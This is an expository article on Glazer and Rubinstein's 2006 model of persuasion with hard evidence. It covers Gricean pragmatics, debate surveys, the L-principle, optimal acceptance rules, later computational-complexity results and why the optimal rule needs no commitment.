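# Glazer and Rubinstein's "A Study in the Pragmatics of Persuasion" (2006)

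## Conversation, debate and evidence before 2006

Pragmatics is the branch of linguistics that studies how listeners infer more from an utterance than its literal meaning. Its best-known theory, by the philosopher Paul Grice, concerns ordinary conversation, in which people try to help each other. In *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, the economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein (2006) proposed a counterpart for situations where one person wants something from the other. In their model, a speaker always wants a "yes" but can show only part of the evidence, and a listener wants to say yes only when the facts justify it. They showed how to find the listener's best rule for judging what the speaker shows her, and proved that she would follow this rule even if she were free to abandon it.

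Glazer and Rubinstein's opening example is an election with ten voters. A speaker who knows how all ten will vote tells a listener that voters a, d and g support candidate A. In a friendly conversation, the listener will probably take the three as typical of the electorate and conclude that A is likely to win. If the speaker wants to convince her that A will win, whether or not it is true, the same remark is weak evidence, because he could have picked out three supporters even if the other seven voters all opposed A. The remark is true in both cases, but the listener's conclusion depends on how she thinks he chose it.

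Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, explained how people communicate when they cooperate. His cooperative principle holds that speakers contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires. Under it he listed four groups of maxims. Under "quantity", speakers give as much information as the exchange needs and no more. Under "quality", they say only what they believe and have evidence for. Under "relation", they are relevant, and under "manner", they are clear, brief and orderly. A listener who assumes that the speaker is following these maxims can infer things the speaker never said, which Grice called implicatures. In one of his examples, a driver standing by a stranded car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by doesn't say that the garage is open, but his answer would be irrelevant if he thought it was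 shut, so the driver concludes that the passer-by thinks it is open, or at least that it may be.

The inference fails without the presumption that the passer-by wants to help. Grice admitted that he had framed the maxims as if talk served only "a maximally effective exchange of information", and that the scheme needed widening to cover attempts to influence other people. He had also been tempted to see the maxims as a kind of contract between talkers, but found that quarrels fitted the idea badly. Rubinstein (2000), in *Economics and Language*, gives an extreme case. One player hides a coin in one of his hands, and the other wins it by guessing which hand holds it. The first player announces that the coin is in his right hand. The guesser would normally take this as an attempt to confuse her.

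In persuasion, the speaker's and listener's interests coincide in some states of the world and conflict in others. They coincide in accept states, where the listener would grant the speaker's request if she knew everything, and conflict in reject states, where she would refuse it. The listener does not know which kind of state she is in, so she can neither trust the speaker's choice of words nor ignore it.

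What the listener can learn depends on the kind of statement the speaker makes. Hard evidence is a statement he can make only in some states, so making it proves that one of those states holds. Cheap talk is a statement he can make in any state, such as "A is going to win", so it proves nothing by itself. It can still convey information when their interests overlap enough, but a speaker who wants acceptance in every state will say whatever is most likely to get it, true or not.

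It also matters whether the listener has commitment, meaning that she can decide in advance how to respond to each statement and keep to that decision after hearing it. If she lacks commitment, economists ask whether her behaviour is part of an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing only his own. Glazer and Rubinstein use a stricter version, sequential equilibrium, in which each party also acts optimally at every point of the game, given beliefs consistent with the strategies.

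### A puzzle about counter-arguments

*Economics and Language* grew out of lectures Rubinstein gave in Cambridge in May 1996. He writes in the book that all his academic research goes back to a childhood wish to understand how people argue. In the third chapter, he observes that Grice's theory is already close to game theory, since Grice's listener reasons about what the speaker expects her to work out. He then turns to debates, in which two parties with opposed interests each try to persuade a third.

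The chapter reports a survey of students at Tel Aviv University. Each student imagined arguing in a public debate that the level of education had recently risen in most of the world's capitals. In one group's version, the opponent had presented indisputable evidence that the level had fallen in Bangkok. The students had equally indisputable evidence of a rise in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo and Brussels, but time to present only one of the four, and were asked which city would make the strongest counter-argument. A second group answered the same question with Amsterdam in place of Bangkok. A third group had no opponent to answer and chose the most convincing city to open with.

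| Task | Chose Manila | Chose Brussels | Chose Mexico City | Chose Cairo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to Bangkok (38 students) | 50% | 21% | 19% | 11% |
| Reply to Amsterdam (62 students) | 3% | 78% | 15% | 5% |
| Opening argument (24 students) | 21% | 33% | 21% | 25% |

The third group is small, and Brussels was the most common choice there too, so some of its score against Amsterdam may reflect general popularity. Popularity cannot explain the results for Manila, which half the students chose against Bangkok but almost none chose against Amsterdam.

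A later survey of about 600 students had similar results. Rubinstein reports it in *Economics, Pragmatics and Seven Traps*, a chapter of his book *Economic Fables*. Against Bangkok, 51 percent picked Manila, 23 percent Mexico City, and 13 percent each Cairo and Brussels. Against Amsterdam, 71 percent picked Brussels. In this slightly different version of the story, the opponent was also the person to be persuaded, and he had already heard that the student held reports on all four cities, which makes silence about Manila more informative.

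Perhaps the students assumed that schools in neighbouring cities improve and decline together. To meet that objection, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, asked 58 people a different question. Two television channels have fixed weekday schedules, and an expert has written five reports, each naming the better channel for one day. An opponent argues for channel A by citing Tuesday's report. The reports for Wednesday and Thursday both favour channel B, and there is time to cite only one. About 69 percent chose Wednesday, although Thursday is the last weekday in Israel and so had the better claim to any extra weight. In a further survey, a friend praises a new band and singles out the musician on the far left. About 66 percent thought it more persuasive to reply that the musician next to him was terrible than that the fourth from the left was. These were small classroom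 surveys, and Glazer and Rubinstein said that more experiments were needed to establish the pattern.

The puzzle is that the rival replies are equally informative. Each reports on one city, and that city's distance from Bangkok has no bearing on how many capitals have improved. Glazer and Rubinstein's answer is that a distant reply amounts to an admission. If a debater answers Bangkok with Mexico City, the listener infers that he had nothing good to report from Manila, so she counts one city for him and two against. If he had said Manila, the count would have been one each. Much like Grice's inferences, this one goes beyond the literal content, but the listener draws it without assuming any goodwill.

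It works, though, only if she expected to hear about Manila. Among people who expected replies in alphabetical order, a different omission would expose the debater. This still doesn't explain why a listener should be better off with any such expectation than with simply counting the arguments.

### The five-aspect debate

Grice derived his maxims from the shared purpose of a conversation. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*, an expository note on the 2001 paper, Glazer and Rubinstein replace that shared purpose with an imaginary designer, who decides how listeners will interpret arguments. The debaters know this and argue to win, while the listener follows her "instincts" and makes no choice of her own. The designer anticipates this behavior and picks the instincts that give the listener the best chance of reaching the conclusion she would have reached with full information,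 subject to a limit on how much she can take in. In *Economic Fables*, Rubinstein offers "evolutionary forces" as a term to hide behind when saying who the designer is, and suggests that a listener who is the boss may be the designer herself.

In the model, five facts, or "aspects", bear on a choice between two outcomes. Each aspect independently favours debater 1 or debater 2 with equal probability, so there are 32 equally likely states. The right outcome is the one that most of the aspects favour. Both debaters know the whole state and the listener knows none of it. A debater can present an aspect only if it favours him, so every argument is hard evidence. The debate allows two arguments in total. If it allowed three, the listener could always choose the right outcome by asking one debater for three favourable aspects.

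A persuasion rule determines which debater wins after each possible course of the debate. The designer wants the rule with the fewest mistakes. A mistake is a state in which the wrong side wins even though both debaters argue as well as they can.

If only one debater speaks, the best rule makes four mistakes. Under this rule, he wins if he can present two aspects from {1, 2, 3} or both aspects from {4, 5}. Glazer and Rubinstein reused the rule in 2006 as the solution to their first example. If the two debaters instead speak simultaneously, with one argument each, the best rule makes five mistakes on average, because in many states the result depends on each side guessing what the other will say.

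Letting one debater answer the other brings the number down to three. This is one of the best rules:

| Debater 1 opens with aspect | Debater 2 wins only by replying with aspect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |

Suppose that only aspects 1 and 2 favour debater 1. He opens with 1, his opponent cannot answer with 2 because it also favours debater 1, and he wins a debate he should have lost. The same happens when only 3 and 4 favour him. The third mistake occurs when only 1, 3 and 5 favour him. He should win, but he loses because debater 2 has an answer to each of them.

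Every rule produces at least three mistakes. Debater 1 wins with an opening argument exactly when that aspect and all the winning replies to it are on his side. A rule therefore amounts to at most five sets of aspects, one for each opening, and he wins if he holds every aspect in at least one set. A set with a single aspect causes five mistakes. A set of two causes one, in the state where he holds only those two aspects, and it covers three of the ten states in which exactly three aspects favour him. A set of three causes none but covers only one of those ten states, so five such sets leave at least five uncovered, and each uncovered state is a mistake. One pair and four triples leave at least three uncovered, for a total of at least four mistakes. Two pairs and three triples leave at least one uncovered, for a total of at least three. Three or more pairs cause at least three mistakes by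 themselves. The one-speaker debate does worse because the speaker can never prove more than two aspects. When there is an opponent, his failure to reply is also evidence, so a single opening argument can establish three.

A numerical example shows the survey puzzle again. Suppose debater 1 opens with aspect 1 and debater 2 replies with aspect 2 or aspect 3. A listener who takes the arguments literally sees one argument on each side and three unknown aspects, so she gives each debater an even chance of being right. Glazer and Rubinstein describe an equilibrium in which the listener follows the rule in the table and interprets the two replies differently. If the reply is aspect 3, she infers that debater 2 could not show aspect 2, and the probability that debater 1 is right rises to 0.75. If the reply is aspect 2, she infers that debater 1 had no winning argument, and the probability falls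 to 0.2.

Such a rule can also look inconsistent. Debater 1 wins if he opens with aspect 1 and debater 2 replies with aspect 3, and he also wins if the two aspects are swapped. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that every best rule has a pair like this, in which neither aspect defeats the other as a reply. A three-mistake rule allows at most eight winning replies, but five aspects form ten pairs, so some pair must have no winning reply in either order.

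The proof removes a reason for calling the Tel Aviv students irrational, because a listener who treats equally informative replies unequally may be using a short debate as well as possible. It does not show that the students were following an optimal rule. The table has no obvious connection with nearness on a map, and Glazer and Rubinstein accept that nobody would state it in ordinary words.

### A listener who can check one fact

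In the debate, the opponent keeps the first speaker honest. Glazer and Rubinstein's *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (2004) has no opponent. Instead, the speaker first says whatever he likes (cheap talk), and the listener may then check the truth about at most one aspect before she accepts or rejects. For example, an applicant may describe his record in two earlier jobs to an employer who has time to call only one of his former bosses.

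Their three-aspect example shows how the listener gains by checking at random. Each aspect is 1 or 0, all eight combinations are equally likely, and she wants to accept if at least two aspects are 1. She asks the speaker to name two aspects that are 1, tosses a fair coin to decide which of them to check, and accepts if it is 1. If at least two aspects are 1, the speaker can name two truthfully and always succeeds. If only one is 1, he has to lie about the second and is caught half the time. If none is 1, he always fails. Three of the eight combinations have exactly one 1, and she wrongly accepts in each with probability 1/2, so the overall probability of error is 3/16.

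She cannot match this without the coin. A constraint that Glazer and Rubinstein call the L-principle rules out fewer than one and a half mistakes, and a listener who never randomises makes a whole number of mistakes, so she makes at least two. She can achieve two by accepting whenever the speaker shows that aspect 1 or aspect 2 is 1. She then errs in the two states where aspect 1 or aspect 2 is the only one in his favour, so her error probability is 1/4.

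The coin makes the speaker's words informative. If he knew which aspect the listener would check, he could say anything about the others at no risk. Because he doesn't know, he has to commit himself on two aspects, and she learns something about both by checking one. The effect is clearer in the paper's courtroom example, where a lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other and the judge can question only one of them. One testimony alone doesn't show whether the two conflict. Suppose each testimony can take ten equally likely forms, and the lawyer must first state what both witnesses said. Checking one of them at random then leads to five expected mistakes across the hundred possible combinations, compared with at least nine without randomness.

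With only two aspects, the listener can always keep her error probability to one third or less. If accept states have a total probability of at most one third, she can reject everybody. Otherwise, reject states have a total probability below two thirds, and she can use the coin. It catches a false claim at least half the time, so she errs less than one third of the time.

In Glazer and Rubinstein's 2004 model, if the listener does not randomize, the speaker may as well choose which aspect to reveal. That version of the model is a special case of the one they published in 2006.

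## The 2006 model and how to find the best rule

The 2006 model has a set X of possible states of the world, divided into accept states A and reject states R. The listener knows only the probability p(x) of each state x. The speaker knows the true state and makes one statement from σ(x), the set of statements available in that state. A statement available only in some states is hard evidence.

One statement can contain several pieces of evidence. If the speaker may stay silent, show document a, show document b or show both, σ(x) has four members. If his time is limited, or the listener can take in only so much, σ(x) excludes bundles that exceed the limit.

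The evidence can also be one-sided. A graduate can show his diploma, but a man without a degree has no document proving that he lacks one. Likewise, a speaker may be able to prove s in some states but unable to prove in the others that s is unavailable. Glazer and Rubinstein built the model to allow for this, so it covers more than the cases in which a state is a list of values and the speaker reveals one of them.

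A persuasion rule f assigns to each statement s a probability f(s) that the listener accepts after hearing it. The listener commits to the rule in advance, although the best rule turns out not to need this commitment. The speaker knows the rule, so in state x he makes the available statement with the highest acceptance probability, denoted α(x). The error probability μ(x) is 1 − α(x) if x is an accept state and α(x) if x is a reject state. An optimal rule minimizes the overall error probability, the sum of p(x)μ(x) over all states, without regard to the speaker's wishes. Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections count equally, but if some mistakes are more serious than others, multiplying each p(x) by the seriousness of a mistake in x leaves the analysis unchanged.

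### Five facts and the L-principle

Glazer and Rubinstein's first example is the one-speaker version of the five-aspect debate, with facts in place of aspects and the same 32 equally likely states. The listener wants to accept if at least three facts support the speaker, but the speaker can show at most two.

Suppose she accepts any two supporting facts. She is then right in every accept state, but she also accepts in the ten states where exactly two facts support him, so her error probability is 10/32. She does better if she accepts only the neighbouring pairs {1,2}, {2,3}, {3,4} and {4,5}. She then wrongly accepts in only four states and wrongly rejects in one, where only facts 1, 3 and 5 support him and he has no neighbouring pair to show. Her error probability falls to 5/32.

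The best one-speaker rule from the debate model is to accept only two facts from {1,2,3} or both from {4,5}, and it leads to four mistakes. A speaker with three supporting facts always has two in the same group, so the listener never wrongly rejects him. She wrongly accepts only when his two supporting facts are 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 2 and 3, or 4 and 5. Any other division into three and two would work equally well. Glazer and Rubinstein find the rule most attractive when one division is already prominent. For example, if the five facts concern Alice, Beth, Christina, Dan and Edward, the listener could find two people of the same gender more persuasive than a man and a woman.

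Glazer and Rubinstein use the L-principle to prove that no rule does better. The principle applies to an accept state x and a set T of reject states when every statement available in x is also available in at least one state in T. In that case, the error probabilities of x and of all the states in T sum to at least one.

To prove this, let s be the statement the speaker makes in x, and let q be the probability that the listener accepts it. The error probability in x is 1 − q. The speaker can also make statement s in some reject state t in T, so he can get acceptance there with probability at least q, which makes the error probability in t at least q. The error probabilities in x and t alone therefore sum to at least one.

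Now let x be the state in which only facts 1, 2 and 3 support the speaker. Whatever he can show there, he can also show in one of three reject states, where his only supporting facts are 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. The error probabilities of these four states therefore sum to at least one. Ten states have exactly three supporting facts, and each gives an inequality of this kind. Each two-fact state appears in three of the inequalities, because any of the remaining three facts could be the third. Adding all ten gives

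a + 3b ≥ 10,

where a is the sum of the error probabilities in the three-fact states and b is the sum in the two-fact states. Under a deterministic rule, each error probability is 0 or 1, so a and b count mistakes. Three mistakes would bring the left side to at most 9, so every deterministic rule makes at least four.

### Two tasks

In another example, the speaker wants to show that his average performance in two tasks was above the population's average. Let x₁ and x₂ be the shares of the population that did worse than he did in the first and second tasks. These scores are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the listener wants to accept if x₁ + x₂ is at least 1. The speaker can reveal only one score.

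Suppose he reveals a score of 0.6. If the listener ignores that he chose which score to reveal, she gives the other score a 60 percent chance of being at least 0.4, so she accepts. By the same reasoning, she accepts any score above 1/2. She can do better with a higher threshold t.

With a threshold of 1/2 or more, she makes two kinds of mistake. She wrongly rejects when both scores are below t but their sum is at least 1. On a square with one score along each side, these states form a triangle with area (2t − 1)²/2. She wrongly accepts when one score is above t and the other is so low that the sum is below 1. These states form two triangles with a combined area of (1 − t)². Her error probability is therefore

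(2t − 1)²/2 + (1 − t)².

The error probability is 1/4 at t = 1/2. Its derivative is 6t − 4, so it is lowest at t = 2/3, where it equals 1/18 + 1/9 = 1/6.

The L-principle also shows that a more complicated rule can't beat the threshold. An accept state forms an L with two reject states if one shares its first score and the other shares its second. Whichever score the speaker reveals in the accept state, one of the two reject states matches it. The table gives three groups of such triples.

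| Accept states | Reject state with the same first score | Reject state with the same second score |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ at most 2/3, sum at least 1 | (x₁, x₂ − 1/3) | (x₁ − 1/3, x₂) |
| x₁ at least 1/3, x₂ at least 2/3, sum at most 4/3 | (x₁, x₂ − 1/3) | (x₁ − 1/3, x₂) |
| x₁ at least 2/3, x₂ at least 1/3, sum at most 4/3 | (x₁, x₂ − 1/3) | (x₁ − 2/3, x₂) |

The accept states in each row form a triangle with area 1/18, and the matching reject states form two more triangles of the same size. None of the nine triangles overlap. The three error probabilities in every triple sum to at least one, so each row contributes at least 1/18 to the overall error probability. The three rows together contribute at least 1/6, and the threshold of 2/3 achieves this bound.

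The size of a score does not always matter. Suppose there are three independent scores, the listener wants to know whether the median is above 1/2, and the speaker can reveal only one. Glazer and Rubinstein show that no rule does better than accepting if the first score is above 1/2 and ignoring the other two, which gives the listener an error probability of 1/4. Under this rule, a first score of 0.9 is no more persuasive than one of 0.6, and a high second score has no effect.

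### Lotteries and the integer programme

The listener could also decide at random whether to accept some statements, for instance by accepting a mixed pair of facts half the time, but this never helps her. In the 2004 model, by contrast, she gained by choosing at random which fact to check.

Suppose that there are finitely many states and that an optimal rule uses some probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Let q be the lowest of them, and let r be the next higher probability in the rule, or 1 if there is none. Let Y be the set of states in which the speaker's best statement is accepted with probability q. Now change the probability of every statement accepted with probability q to some other value between 0 and r. This affects only the states in Y, because in every other state the speaker either has a statement accepted with probability at least r or has none that the listener ever accepts.

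If the combined probability of the accept states in Y is at least that of the reject states in Y, raising q to r cannot increase the overall error probability. Otherwise, lowering q to 0 reduces it. Either way, the new rule is at least as good and has one fewer intermediate probability. Repeating the step removes them all, so some optimal rule is deterministic. With infinitely many states, deterministic rules can get arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error probability. In the five-facts example, therefore, no rule, deterministic or random, has an error probability below 4/32.

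This result reduces the search for an optimal rule to an integer programme, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers. For each state x, the variable μ(x) is 1 if the listener makes a mistake there and 0 if she does not. The programme minimises the sum of p(x)μ(x), subject to the inequality that the L-principle gives for each accept state x and set T. Only the minimal sets are needed, those from which no reject state could be dropped.

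The rule follows from where the solution places the mistakes. The listener accepts a statement if it is available in at least one accept state marked 0 and every reject state where it is available is marked 1. She rejects all other statements.

This rule makes no mistake in a state marked 0. If it is a reject state, the listener accepts none of the statements available there. If it is an accept state, she accepts at least one. Otherwise, each statement available there would also be available in some reject state marked 0. The accept state and those reject states would then form an L whose marks sum to zero, which would violate the programme's constraint.

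### When the listener can ask questions

So far, the speaker has chosen what to show. Sher (2014), in *Persuasion and dynamic communication*, compared this with a conversation in which the listener can ask for particular evidence. The speaker first claims that some state holds (cheap talk). The listener then either rejects him or asks for one of the statements that would be available in that state, possibly choosing at random. She accepts if he produces it. Sher proved that a more elaborate conversation would not serve her better, provided the speaker can still present evidence only once.

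Sher found a single optimisation problem that covers both situations. Let β(x, m) be the probability that the listener asks for statement m after the speaker claims accept state x. The problem is to minimise the sum of p(x)μ(x) under two constraints:

- In each accept state x, the speaker tells the truth, so μ(x) is 1 minus the sum of β(x, m) over all statements m in σ(x).
- In each reject state y, the speaker may claim any accept state x, so μ(y) is at least the sum of β(x, m) over those statements m in σ(x) that he can also make in y.

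The solution gives an optimal rule for the 2006 model if each μ must be 0 or 1. Without that requirement, it gives the best rule for a listener who can ask questions. Questions help her only if the speaker cannot predict them, since he could answer a predictable question before she asked it.

In the five-fact example, the listener can make fewer mistakes if the speaker names three facts that he says support him and she asks for two of them, picked at random. If he has at least three, he always succeeds. If he has only two, he must name a false one, and he succeeds only when she happens to ask for the two true ones, with probability 1/3. If he has fewer than two, he always fails. The ten two-fact states each contribute 1/3 of a mistake, so the expected number of mistakes falls from 4 to 10/3, and the error probability from 12.5 percent to about 10.4 percent. She cannot do better, because Sher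 showed that the L-principle still holds when the listener asks questions. This means a + 3b is still at least 10, so a + b is at least 10/3.

Dropping the whole-number requirement from Glazer and Rubinstein's programme does not always give the right answer, though. In one of Sher's examples, a state consists of three digits, each 0 or 1, and all eight states are equally likely. The listener wants to accept if the number of ones is even, and the speaker can prove one digit. The best rule without questions has an error probability of 3/8. With questions, the speaker claims a state and the listener asks him to prove a random digit of it. In a reject state, he can claim an accept state that differs in only one digit, so he escapes detection with probability 2/3, and the error probability is 1/3. The relaxed L-programme allows 1/4, which no rule can reach. The L-principle requires only that each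 statement be available in some reject state. It does not account for how many of the listener's possible questions the speaker could answer in the same reject state.

Sher also identified a condition, "foresight", under which the listener gains nothing by asking questions. It holds if every accept state x has a statement that is hardest to forge, meaning that in any reject state where the speaker can make it, he can also make every other statement in σ(x). The speaker can then present that statement without being asked, and the listener has no reason to ask for anything else. For example, if evidence comes in grades and anyone who can fake a high grade can also fake all the lower ones, the highest grade available is the hardest to forge. The five facts example fails this condition. A speaker with facts 1, 2 and 3 can show the pair {1,2}, but so can a speaker whose only supporting facts are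 1 and 2, who cannot show {1,3}. The same problem arises with the first speaker's other pairs.

Under foresight, finding an optimal rule becomes a minimum cut problem on a network. The listener chooses in which accept states to accept. She must then accept in every reject state where the speaker can make all the statements available in at least one of the chosen states. Her error probability is the probability of the accept states she leaves out plus that of the reject states in which she accepts. Foresight also guarantees that some optimal rule treats equivalent pieces of evidence alike. Without questions, no optimal rule for the five facts does so, because the listener has to favour some pairs over others.

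### The difficulty of computing an optimal rule

Standard minimum-cut algorithms can quickly find the best rule with questions. But Sher proved that finding an optimal rule in the 2006 model is NP-hard in general. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

The proof translates a known hard problem, set cover, into a persuasion problem. The set cover problem is to find the fewest sets, from a given collection, that together contain every element. Sher turns each element into an accept state and each set into a reject state. Each set has a statement, which is available in the accept states for its elements and in its own reject state. Each accept state is more probable than all the reject states combined, so under an optimal rule the listener accepts in every accept state. Each statement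 she accepts also makes her wrongly accept in one reject state, so the optimal rule accepts only the statements of the fewest sets that together contain every element.

Even finding a rule close to the best one can be hard. Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas (2020), in *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence*, measured rules by the probability of a right decision. The better of two rules, accepting everybody and rejecting everybody, is right at least half the time, so it comes within a factor of 2 of the optimum. They proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a smaller constant factor unless P = NP. The hard cases therefore include some in which a nearly perfect rule exists, but finding any rule that is right much more than half the time is intractable.

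The best rule is easier to approximate if each state has few statements. Hoefer and colleagues gave an algorithm that comes within a factor of 1.1 of the optimum when no state has more than two statements, and another that comes within a factor of 2 − 1/d² when no state has more than d. An exact optimum is easy to find if there is only one accept state or only one reject state.

Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2021), in *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification*, found a similar divide in a closely related problem, where a person reports a type, such as a level of creditworthiness, and can imitate some other types but not all. Finding the best way to classify people is NP-hard even with two outcomes that everyone ranks the same way. It becomes a minimum-cut problem if imitation is transitive, meaning that anyone who can imitate a second type can also imitate every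 type that the second type can. A person's own type is then the hardest report to forge, so Sher's foresight condition holds.

These results look different if the aim is to make few mistakes. A rule that is right 98 percent of the time is almost as accurate as one that is right 99 percent of the time, but it makes twice as many mistakes. If all states are equally likely, minimising mistakes is the same as a problem that computer scientists call Positive-Negative Partial Set Cover, which is to choose a collection of statements that leaves out few accept states and takes in few reject states. Chlamtáč, Makarychev and Vakilian (2023), in *Approximating Red-Blue Set Cover and Minimum Monotone Satisfying Assignment*, gave an algorithm that keeps the number of mistakes within a factor of roughly the cube root of the number of statements of the minimum, ignoring logarithmic terms. With 1,000 statements,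 that factor is about ten.

A third measure is the number of accept states in which the listener accepts minus the number of reject states in which she accepts. The rule that maximises this margin also minimises mistakes. *Maximizing the Margin between Desirable and Undesirable Elements in a Covering Problem* (Boileau, Hong and colleagues, 2025) proves that guaranteeing even a fixed fraction of the best margin is NP-hard.

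Only the designer of the rule faces this difficulty. Once the listener has fixed the rule, the speaker just has to look through his available statements for the most persuasive one. In other models, the speaker's task can be hard too. In *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024), for example, he may report any selection of facts to a listener who updates her beliefs based on what he reports, and deciding whether some selection would convince her is NP-complete.

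## Why the best rule needs no commitment

So far, the listener has fixed her rule before the speaker says anything. Glazer and Rubinstein proved that when the number of states is finite, she doesn't need this commitment, because no statement would make her want to depart from an optimal rule. In other settings, the power to commit is often valuable. For example, a government may deter kidnappers by promising never to pay a ransom, but once they hold a hostage it may prefer to pay.

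### The television guest

In their example, a television producer wants a guest with clear political views and doesn't care what the views are. A candidate is a hawk with probability 0.2, a dove with probability 0.2, a pretender with probability 0.3, or an ignorant person with probability 0.3. Anyone can stay silent. Hawks can also talk like hawks, doves can talk like doves, and pretenders can talk like either.

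Suppose a candidate talks like a dove, and the producer considers only who could have done so. That leaves doves, with probability 0.2, and pretenders, with probability 0.3. The chance that he is a real dove is 40 percent, so she turns him down. She turns down hawkish candidates for the same reason, so she invites nobody and her error probability is 0.4. The optimal rule is to invite anyone who talks like a hawk or a dove. She then errs only by inviting pretenders, so her error probability is 0.3.

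Whether the producer would still want to follow this rule after the interview depends on how pretenders behave. Let q be the probability that a pretender talks like a dove rather than a hawk. Inviting a candidate who talks like a dove is at least as likely to be right as wrong if 0.3q is at most 0.2, so q can be at most 2/3. The same is true of a candidate who talks like a hawk if 0.3(1 − q) is at most 0.2, so q must be at least 1/3. The producer is therefore willing to follow the rule for any q from 1/3 to 2/3. At q = 1/2, for instance, a candidate who talks like a dove is a real dove with probability 4/7.

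Glazer and Rubinstein call equal mixing by the pretender a "knife-edge condition", but with their numbers, a third of the possible values of q make the rule credible. Equal mixing would be necessary only if the probability of a pretender were 0.4, with hawks and doves still at 0.2 each. Above 0.4, no value of q would make the rule credible, but the rule would also no longer be optimal, because inviting nobody would lead to fewer errors.

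### Crowds and bridges

Glazer and Rubinstein show in Proposition 3 that in a finite problem every optimal rule is credible, meaning that the listener follows it in some sequential equilibrium of the game without commitment. They prove this by recasting the problem as one of crowd control.

Each state becomes a crowd on one bank of a river, with a size equal to the state's probability. Each statement becomes a bridge, which a crowd can use only if the statement is available in its state. Only crowds from accept states are welcome on the far bank. An official who cannot tell who is welcome sets the probability that each bridge is open. Each person then heads for a bridge with the highest chance of being open among those he can use. The official wants to maximise the number of welcome people who cross minus the number of unwelcome people who do. This net flow equals the total probability of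 the accept states minus the listener's error probability, so the best bridge policy corresponds to an optimal persuasion rule.

Some people can choose among several equally good bridges, and the proof depends on how these people divide among the bridges. Let a bridge's balance be the number of welcome people heading for it minus the number of unwelcome people. If the official could reconsider after seeing the crowds, she would open every bridge with a positive balance and close every bridge with a negative one. Her regret is the net flow she would gain by doing so. The policy is credible if some division of the crowds leaves her with no regret.

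Take an optimal policy and the division that gives the least regret, and suppose that some regret remains. Suppose also that it comes from a bridge that has a negative balance but some chance of being open. (If it comes from a bridge with a positive balance and some chance of being closed, a mirror image of the argument applies.) Among the bridges with a negative balance and some chance of being open, find the lowest probability of being open, and mark all those that have it. Then look for unwelcome people on marked bridges who could use an unmarked bridge with the same probability. If that bridge has a balance of zero, mark it too, and continue until there are no more to add. There are now two cases:

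- **The unwelcome people on the marked bridges have no equally good bridge elsewhere.** They outnumber the welcome people there, so the official can increase the net flow by slightly lowering the probability that the marked bridges are open. This contradicts the assumption that her policy was optimal.
- **Some of them could use an equally good unmarked bridge.** That bridge must have a positive balance, or it would already have a mark. A chain of bridges now connects it to one with a negative balance. Move a few unwelcome people from each bridge in the chain to the next. They lose nothing, because all these bridges are equally likely to be open. The bridges in the middle keep a balance of zero, while the balances at both ends move towards zero. Regret falls, which contradicts the assumption that it was already as low as possible.

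Both cases are impossible, so the least regret is zero.

In the television example, one such move is enough. If every pretender talks like a dove, dovish talk has a balance of 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 and hawkish talk has a balance of 0.2. Moving a third of the pretenders, with a total probability of 0.1, from dovish to hawkish talk changes the balances to 0 and 0.1. The producer is then willing to invite both kinds of candidate.

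The proof leaves a small gap for statements that nobody makes. Suppose a speaker in an accept state has two documents, neither of which is available in any other state. A rule that accepts the first and rejects the second makes no mistakes, so it is optimal. But if he did show the second, the listener would know that she should accept, so sequential equilibrium rules out rejecting it. She can accept the second document as well without affecting the outcome, and in general such changes never raise her error probability, so commitment still has no value.

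The two-tasks example has infinitely many states, so Proposition 3 does not cover it, but a direct check gives the same result. Suppose the speaker always reveals his higher score, t. The other score is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and t, and accepting is right if that score is at least 1 − t. For t of at least 1/2, the probability that accepting is right is (2t − 1)/t, which exceeds 1/2 exactly when t exceeds 2/3, the threshold in the optimal rule. At a score of 0.6, for instance, the probability is only 1/3.

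### Worse equilibria

Credibility guarantees only that some equilibrium supports the rule. The television example has another equilibrium, in which every candidate stays silent and the producer invites nobody. She learns nothing from silence, so she sees a 40 percent chance that the candidate has clear views and turns him down. If someone did speak, she would take him for a pretender, so nobody gains by speaking. Her error probability is 0.4, compared with 0.3 under the optimal rule. If she could commit to the optimal rule, she would avoid this outcome. The theorem shows that commitment cannot improve on the best equilibrium, but it does not guarantee that the parties will reach that equilibrium.

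One response is to assume that speakers tell the truth when they have nothing to gain by hiding it. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017) studied such "truth-leaning" equilibria and, as Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024) explain in *Score-based mechanisms*, identified the kinds of evidence for which commitment then gives the listener no advantage. This assumption also eliminates the silent equilibrium above. If hawks and doves speak candidly whenever silence is no better, the producer would reject both kinds of talk only if at least two thirds of pretenders talked like doves and at least two thirds like hawks, which is impossible.

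### A third action

Glazer and Rubinstein gave an example with three actions in which commitment does help. State 1 has probability 0.4 and state 2 has probability 0.6. The speaker can show document a in either state but document b only in state 2. He always prefers the high action to the middle one and the middle one to the low one. The listener's payoffs are as follows:

| Action | Listener's payoff in state 1 | Listener's payoff in state 2 |
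|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | −1 |
| Middle | −1 | 1 |
| Low | 0 | 0 |

With commitment, the listener can respond to b with the middle action and to a with the low one. In state 2 the speaker shows b, so she gets 1 there and 0 in state 1, for an expected payoff of 0.6. This is her best rule without lotteries. But once she sees a, she knows the state is 1 and prefers the high action. If the speaker expects that, he shows a in state 2 as well. Without commitment, every equilibrium gives her 0.2, the same as if she ignored the documents and always took the middle action.

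Commitment helps the listener even more if she can randomize. Suppose the speaker values the middle action halfway between the other two. If the speaker shows *a*, the listener can toss a fair coin to choose between the high and low actions. In state 2 the speaker is still just willing to show *b*, and the listener's expected payoff rises to 0.8.

### The search for a general principle

Glazer and Rubinstein noted that their model is a special case of a leader-follower problem, in which a leader commits to her future moves and a follower responds. In such problems, the leader's best plan is generally not credible. They knew of no general theorem that explained why it was credible in their model.

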